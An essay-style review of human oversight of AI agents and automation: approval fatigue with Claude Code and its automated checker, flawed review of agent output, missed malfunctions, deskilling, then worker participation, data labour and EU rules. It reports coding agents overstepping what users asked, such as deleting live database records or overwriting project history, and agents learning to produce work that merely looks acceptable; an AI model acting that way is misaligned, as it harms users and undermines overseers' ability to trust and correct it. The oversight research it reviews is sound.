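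Mitchell and colleagues point out that a reviewer has to track the agent's goal, its plan, what it has done so far and what the next step could lead to. Most of this information is in long logs that grow faster than anyone can read them. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute, since it may not reflect what led to the action.

Approval fatigue sets in when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In Anthropic's earlier figures, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 they accepted 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The number of users who avoid the prompts is more revealing. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python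 program to run, which permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more carefully than single commands. That is probably right, but people can also reject a plan without spotting a danger, because they prefer a different approach.

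### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated checker, a model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks the risky ones.

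The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the checker blocked 937 (89%). The full breakdown follows from Anthropic's counts:

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both safeguards would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

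Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue is still a likely explanation, since people in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's flight simulator also became worse at catching failures within about 20 minutes. But fatigue can't explain every mistaken approval, because testers who had just begun still approved about five dangerous commands in six.

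The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer might read more carefully if a mistake could wipe out months of their work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't show how often developers catch such commands at work, but they would have to catch them more than six times as often as the testers did to match the checker.

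A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this test, so false alarms matter too. An earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, but it also missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The 17% comes from a small sample and an older checker, but it illustrates that real mistakes are often less obvious than the planted commands.

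Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm the user had not asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. If those systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious harm would turn up in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, and the advantage of automated sessions would disappear. Users also chose their mode, and may have chosen differently for risky projects.

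On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The user is now mostly on the loop, since the agent carries on unless the checker or the user stops it. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, reports that business users of the new mode complete about 25% more code changes.

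Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible if "review" means studying the change. Anthropic's own experiment gives little reason to think that another approval prompt would be enough.

### Checking finished work

Users also have to check what an agent has produced. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched the agent work, but they put a lot of effort into supervision before it started. They set limits on what it could do, drafted plans with it, and split large tasks into small ones.

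Many interviewees took shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's results. They assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. They skimmed the output for anything odd. They also trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well, and one developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before. Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line of any code that a larger system depended on. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of material rather than laziness. Their findings come from seventeen interviews, which can't measure how much damage the shortcuts do.

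Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what happens when code passes its tests but is still wrong. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the last two, it passed every check but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

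Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In one task, the program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. To find this defect, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance was not zero. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal it.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but many of them did not check in a way that could expose the defect. They examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. Two more participants succeeded by other routes.

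Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where it remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Better programmers fixed more defects, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. The overall rate is weak evidence about professional software, because the tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

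A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In these studies, an AI agent carried out tasks in a web browser and showed its steps in a log with screenshots.

In the first study, participants asked an AI agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer.

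The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart emphasises the process.

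For the third study, the researchers built a display around requirements and assumptions, with links to the full log. Participants judged about as many answers correctly with the display (37 of 48) as with the ordinary log (35 of 48). When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the display and 271 with the log. When they missed an error, however, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 with the log.

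The likely reason is that the new display repeated the agent's claims. If the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the list showed a green tick beside that requirement. The study had 12 participants, so the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain, but the design fault would matter in any review tool that takes its evidence from the agent being reviewed.

### Noticing that a system has got worse

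A reviewer may also have to notice that a system which used to work well no longer does. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a test of this with heart sounds. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The instructions said the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

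The AI's accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally zero. In the last block, the sound and the picture of the sound wave also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change it. Researchers expected this method, called cognitive forcing, to make people more independent.

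Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so they must have rejected its advice more often than they followed it. Yet only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Requiring people to answer before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it suggests that answering first isn't a reliable safeguard.

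Participants' first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so tiredness can't explain the fall in final accuracy. In the later blocks, the AI led people to abandon more correct answers than wrong ones. Participants also became less confident in their first answers, though these were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the promise of 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

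A real malfunction would rarely take an AI from 90% to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline could be harder to notice, though a physician could also consult the patient, other test results and colleagues.

### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In the short term, people become less attentive as they approve a long series of mostly harmless requests. Over months or years, they may also lose the skill they need to judge the agent's work, as Bainbridge warned could happen to plant operators.

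Anthropic's experiment supports the short-term part of the argument. Some of the most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, according to The Hospitalist.

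The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, before and after AI was introduced. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise, and guessed that relying too much on AI was part of the reason.

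However, the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the centres. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

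| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six more experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. Several of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase. The two studies make loss of skill a reasonable concern, but they don't establish that using AI causes it.

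Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues are already adapting by planning more carefully and giving agents smaller tasks. People can also intervene successfully, as one person did in a UK AI Security Institute test by stopping an agent from making an unauthorised change.

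Mitchell and colleagues respond to another objection, that better explanations will make review easier. They agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that a tired or deskilled reviewer will not use them well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study supports this caution, since their display made people faster and more confident but not clearly more accurate.

A third objection is that better-trained agents will need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated this, and that agents trained on people's approval may learn to produce work that merely looks acceptable. It is harder to dismiss the narrower objection that there is little case for having people approve every command if an automated checker, even an imperfect one, catches far more dangerous commands than they do.

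### Which remedies work

Asking people for fewer approvals can reduce approval fatigue. An agent can work in a sandbox, where its mistakes can't affect anything outside, or a checker can approve routine steps. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and submit it all for review at once. But Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts won't be enough unless people examine the remaining ones properly. Large batches can also lead to repeated reviews. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

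Organisations can reserve human attention for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting shared files, making payments or changing live systems, but they need to identify those actions correctly. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the earlier checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so "Do you want to overwrite the shared history?" would be a better question than a request to approve a line of code. None of these studies tested such prompts.

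Independent evidence looks more promising. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who produced evidence of a hidden defect recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases, so the main difficulty was finding a test that would reveal it. A reviewer can get such evidence by working out the expected result before running the program, or by asking someone who didn't write the code to design the tests. Asking the agent to check its own work is less independent, because its tests may repeat a misunderstanding in the code. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews trusted a report more when two different agents agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake.

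Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasons for them. This gives it some independence, because a persuasive excuse can't influence its decision. Human reviewers usually read the agent's explanation first. A review screen could show them the original request beside the actual change, and reveal the explanation only after they have made an initial judgement.

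That would let the reviewer form a view first, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend because people tend to stick to the first answer they see. But the heart-sound experiment shows that people can form a correct view and still abandon it. Forming a view first may work better if the reviewer has to give a reason for changing their mind, or if a third person settles disagreements. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making an independent judgement each time may also preserve the skill, though it takes extra time.

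Regular practice without AI is meant to protect the same skill. Doctors at the Polish centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, but their detection rate in those fell. If AI caused the fall, occasional practice without it isn't enough by itself. Practice might need to include feedback on what the doctor missed, but neither colonoscopy study tested that.

Some problems are better handled by someone who can see many cases at once. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which a person follows results over time and can have the system retrained or redesigned. A hospital that later learned the correct diagnoses could have detected the failing heart-sound AI very quickly. An AI that was still 96% accurate would make four or more mistakes in only about one in 2,300 sets of ten recordings. The participants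 had no correct answers to compare with, so the failure was much harder for them to notice.

Employers can also test the reviewers by planting known errors and recording whether anyone catches them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed error as a signal that someone needs a break, a different task or more training. The planted errors might also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 that came after a correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people. Participants' success rate also rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after they saw how their earlier solutions had done, although practice may explain part of this.

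Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that recording what reviewers miss is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the records to decide who needs a rest or who should be fired, and reviewers who fear being fired may start rejecting harmless work to protect themselves.

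## Whether the people in the loop have a say

Employers can use records of missed errors to help reviewers or to punish them, and reviewers seldom have a say in which. Participatory management would give them a say. Researchers have tested the idea since the 1940s and have some evidence of what changes when workers share in decisions.

### Factories, mines and print shops

The best-known early experiment took place at a pyjama factory in Virginia. Its personnel manager, Lester Coch, and the psychologist John French wanted to know why workers resisted changes to their jobs. In *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), they compared four groups whose jobs changed slightly. Managers simply told 18 pressers about their new method and piece rate. A group of 13 workers who folded pyjamas had representatives who helped to work out their new method and rate. In two groups of examiners, with eight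 and seven members, everybody helped to design the new job.

The pressers' output stayed at around 50 units an hour, against a standard of 60, and 17% of them left within 40 days. The folders passed the standard within two weeks, the examiners ended up about 14% above their old output, and nobody in either job left. The groups did different work, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But when the remaining pressers later moved to another job with full participation, they recovered quickly too.

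Management had already decided to change the jobs, and the workers influenced only how they changed. When French and two colleagues repeated the experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory, participation made no difference to output, possibly because the workers there had a say only in minor decisions.

Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, studied British coal mining in 1951. Small teams used to do the whole job of getting coal and organised the work themselves. With new machinery, mines divided the job among about 40 men on three shifts, each dependent on the one before. Trist and Bamforth linked the change to low output, absence and stress, and argued that the teams' control over their own work had helped the old method succeed. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the miners lost the meaningful parts of their job to a design that nobody had discussed with them.

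In Scandinavia, trade unions applied the idea to computers. The computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with Norway's metalworkers' union in the early 1970s so that its members could learn enough about new systems to negotiate over them. In the 1980s, researchers and print workers in the UTOPIA project designed page-layout tools together, using cardboard mock-ups of the equipment. This approach became known as participatory design, and its founders wanted to give workers more power as well as better tools.

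Later reviews found smaller benefits than Coch and French had. In 1994 the management researcher John Wagner re-examined the existing studies and concluded that participation improves performance and satisfaction, but on average by so little that its practical value is doubtful. Many studies had also used one questionnaire to ask the same people how much say they had and how well they worked, which can exaggerate the connection between the two.

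In a more recent and more encouraging experiment, Sherry Jueyu Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly assigned 65 work groups in a Chinese factory, with 1,752 workers, to two kinds of weekly meeting. In about half the groups, the supervisor stepped aside for 20 minutes while workers discussed their work and set goals. After six weeks, these groups were about 10% more productive than the others, and the gain lasted at least nine more weeks. But a 2022 review by Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer found that laws giving workers representation in company decisions had little or no effect on firms or workers. One explanation they give is that these laws grant workers little real authority.

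### From being informed to deciding

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, ranked eight degrees of public influence, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed informing and consulting people as tokenism when nothing guaranteed that their views would affect decisions.

A scale shorter than Arnstein's ladder is enough to describe how much say people who work with AI have. They may be informed about a decision, consulted before it, able to stop it, or able to make it. Many human-in-the-loop designs let people stop a decision, a power that is not one of Arnstein's rungs. How much say people have also depends on which decision is being made, because someone with full control over one case may have no control over the system that produced it.

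| Person | Power over a single case | Usual power over how the system is built and run |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller on an online platform | Decides one vote towards the label | Informed of the rules |
| Radiologist correcting a hospital's model | Decides the correction | Consulted, if the hospital asks |
| Operator training a company's robot | Can stop the robot and take over | Consulted at most |
| Developer approving a coding agent's actions | Can stop the action | Decides which actions need approval, unless an employer does |

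These positions are typical, but the same activity can give a person more or less power in different settings. A person who corrects a model for her own website decides what the model is for and which answers are right. If a company hires her to make the same corrections, the company can decide what the model is for and overrule her.

The right to stop something does not always give a person more influence than being consulted. A developer who can refuse any of an AI agent's commands, but clicks through hundreds of them out of approval fatigue, may have less influence than a colleague whose manager asked once which folders the agent should never touch.

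### The case for calling it participation

The best argument for counting labelling and correcting as participation is that they change what the system does, often more than a meeting would. Coch and French's examiners redesigned one job in one factory, while the 40 or so contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT influenced the replies that a great many people received. If a hospital's radiologists label faint shadows as suspicious, the software will flag faint shadows, whatever the managers intended.

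People also know things they can't easily put into a policy. A radiologist might struggle to write a rule for when a shadow is worrying but have no trouble judging a thousand examples. Labelling may let her express that knowledge better than sitting on a committee would.

Some projects also give workers a way to influence the rules. *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) followed 75 people who labelled objects and actions in Korean television clips for a government project. The workers, employed by six social enterprises, included older people, disabled people and North Korean defectors. Their group leaders met once or twice a month, shared advice and passed suggestions to the labelling tool's developers, then reported back to the workers in group chats. The project also cut or replaced some of its 2,100 categories, leaving 1,763, because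 the official classifications didn't suit the material.

This is consultation through representatives on the scale, similar to the arrangement for the pyjama folders. The labellers had a way to complain, which anonymous workers on a website lack, but the project's organisers could still reject their suggestions.

### Who sets the task, the categories and the terms

The opposing argument is that people can influence a system without having a say in it. A radiologist's labels may shift the software in a direction she never intended, and she may not learn what the software was for. She also can't use a label to object to the list of labels, for example if it lacks an "uncertain" option.

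Milagros Miceli and colleagues observed work at two annotation companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), they reported that clients' interests and priorities largely determined how annotators interpreted images. Clients passed classifications down through managers, and most people treated them as a technical matter rather than someone's choice. This weakens the common explanation that biased labels come from biased annotators, since the annotators may be faithfully applying a client's biased categories.

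Miceli and other colleagues then spent two and a half years working with data workers at companies in the same two countries to improve records of how datasets are made. The project included 33 interviews and five design workshops. It shows that data workers can help design the documents that govern their work, though clients still commissioned the datasets and decided what to do with them.

Projects that call themselves participatory also often stop at consultation. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues examined 80 research papers on designing AI with the people it would affect, and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them.

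| What participants did or could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help to shape the system's purpose and scope | 8 |
| Influence the model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

In 74 projects, the leaders chose who took part. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours" but thought that was better than nothing. Others blamed budgets, deadlines and targets set by senior managers. These constraints are real, but a hospital that has time to ask radiologists about the colour of a warning box could use some of that time to ask how many missed tumours they would accept.

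The zero in the last row partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. They looked for papers describing the design of an AI system, and a project whose participants rejected AI at the first meeting would probably not have produced one. This selection method explains the low figures for purpose and model less easily.

### What data workers report

In the United States, the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, written with the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers and 15 interviews. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time.

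Their complaints also concern the quality of the work. About 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. More than half of those whose employer set an expected time for each task thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union that wants to organise these workers helped run the survey, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. But having too little time to check answers is an obvious source of errors, and workers are usually the first to know about the problem.

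*Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (Rani and Williams, 2026) reports similar problems from surveys that the International Labour Organization carried out in India and Kenya in 2022 and 2023. Kenyan data workers earned about $1.10 an hour. In India, outsourcing companies' employees earned $2.20 an hour, less than the $3.90 that independent workers made on task websites. In both countries, about half or more of the workers had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

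Workers often felt pressure to label unclear items. Rani and Williams want them to be able to flag ambiguous data without losing pay or damaging their quality scores. This would give workers much less say than setting the categories would, but it would keep forced guesses from being treated as reliable labels.

Better pay doesn't necessarily give workers a say. The well-paid professionals who write rubrics for AI developers can decide what goes into them, which is more control than most labellers have, but the developer still decides which tasks need rubrics and whether to use the scores.

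### Cleaners and their robots

The same gap between knowledge and authority appears when people work alongside a finished product. *Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) draws on 20 months of research at an American airport that had introduced four floor-cleaning robots during the pandemic. The manufacturer supplied the robots free and used the airport to test new software and parts. The cleaners, who worked for a contractor, had to deal with the robots' breakdowns.

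The robots stopped, spilled water or jerked back and forth when passengers walked close to them. Cleaners concluded that the robots needed quiet surroundings, which matched the manufacturer's description of the conditions they were designed for. Airport administrators still ran them during the day, when passengers could see them, partly to reassure travellers with new technology.

Cleaners also reported near misses, including a robot that only just avoided a passenger who had stopped to look at a phone. One cleaner, Scott (a pseudonym), had watched a demonstration but wanted proper training so he wouldn't have to radio a supervisor about every fault. Even the senior shift manager with the most training said nobody had taught him five of the 14 maintenance tasks on his checklist. Four cleaners suggested an app for sending a robot to a spill, because the robots could only follow a fixed route.

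The cleaners had very little formal power over the robots, but some removed the scrubbers or emptied the water tank so that a robot could keep moving and disinfecting with its ultraviolet light, although it no longer washed the floor. Bainbridge's plant operators had similarly worked around a design they couldn't change. Such fixes help people get through a shift, but they hide the problem from anyone who only checks whether the robot is running.

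Kang and Fox's study is good evidence that the cleaners knew about hazards that mattered to the airport, and that the airport had no reliable way to act on what they knew. Kang and Fox didn't test whether following the cleaners' advice would have reduced spills or near misses.

### Building the rules together

WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, gave participants much more power. It produced software for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that need it. Somebody has to decide where each donation goes, for example to a nearby church or to a poorer neighbourhood further away.

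Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff helped build models of their own views. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty and how recently they had received food, and a model learned from their choices. They could also write their own scoring rules, then keep whichever model represented them better. When a donation arrived, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the software combined the rankings using the Borda count, a voting method.

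With three options, the Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Suppose three models rank a shelter first, a school second and a food pantry third, while two rank the school first, the pantry second and the shelter third. The shelter gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, the school gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and the pantry gets 2. The school wins because no model ranked it last, whereas a simple majority vote would have chosen the shelter. Whoever picks the voting method therefore also has power over the result. In WeBuildAI, the researchers picked it, though participants helped decide how much weight each group's votes should have.

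This project was participatory because its participants could see a model of their own views, reject it, and know how it would count. Contractors who rank chatbot answers to train language models make similar comparisons, but they can usually do none of these things.

Lee and colleagues reported that taking part made the process seem fairer to participants. Participation also changed the results. In tests on past donations, the software spread food more fairly than the charity's staff had, without losing efficiency. But "more fairly" here partly means closer to what the participants had asked for. Tests on past donations also couldn't measure how often the software would make a bad match in daily use, or establish whether it would fail safely.

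The project did help expose inconsistencies in how staff made decisions, which is closer to reliability. Similarly, in labelling, Nakamura, Tan and Yean agreed with each other much more often after they rewrote an unclear rule, which they could do because they were the researchers as well as the labellers. An outsourced annotator who noticed the same problem would have needed the client's permission to fix it.

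These cases suggest that participation improves reliability when workers know about a fault and can change what causes it, but they don't show how large the effect is. A direct test would let some teams of annotators revise their categories, give other teams fixed ones, and compare both groups' labels with answers established independently, such as biopsy results. Agreement within a team would not be enough, because people who write the rules together may come to share a mistake.

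Workers have gained firmer powers through bargaining. After the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike, Hollywood studios agreed not to require writers to use AI, so writers can refuse it, a power that none of the 80 research projects offered. In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect, before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Both arrangements give workers power to block some uses of technology, but their main purpose is to protect workers, and they don't by themselves make AI more accurate.

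### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act gives some power to the people who oversee AI and much less to those who work under it. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring or managing workers and AI in certain products such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A radiologist in this role should therefore be able to reject the software's reading of a scan, but the hospital remains free to decide how to organise the work.

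Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The European Parliament's draft would have gone further and made employers consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement", according to a 2023 newsletter from the HR Policy Association, an employers' group. The final article dropped this requirement, which moved workers from the second level of the scale to the first. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* states that other EU and national laws can still require consultation.

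None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would normally include mammogram software. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

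The amendment also moved machinery, including industrial robots, out of the AI Act's main regime and into the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must add AI requirements to those rules by August 2028. These must include the AI Act's requirement for human oversight but need not include its duty to inform workers, so people who work beside robots may have to rely on other laws for that. The amendment replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their understanding. The older wording would have been more useful to someone like Scott, who had seen a demonstration but wanted training.

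### New rights for platform workers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), should give stronger rights to couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Software may assign their jobs, set their pay and shut them out of the app.

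The EU's gig work directive gives workers information about platforms' automated systems, human review of significant decisions, and a way to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It also provides for informing and consulting workers' representatives. If software flags a courier's account for closure, a human reviews the decision, but that reviewer works for the platform. The courier has a say through the right to contest the decision and through the workers' representatives.

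Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did so in time, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, with about half of the other countries still debating bills. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) reported a month earlier, in *Employees without Employers*, that the chamber representing Germany's states had been urging the government to present a draft. Until a country writes the directive into law, its workers generally can't enforce it against a private company.

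The directive covers online tasks as well as deliveries, so it could give some European data labellers a right to be consulted, through their representatives, about the software that assigns and scores their work. It doesn't apply to platform work done outside the EU, so it excludes the workers in India and Kenya. Even in Europe, the consultation concerns the software that manages the labellers, so the client can still choose the categories without asking them.
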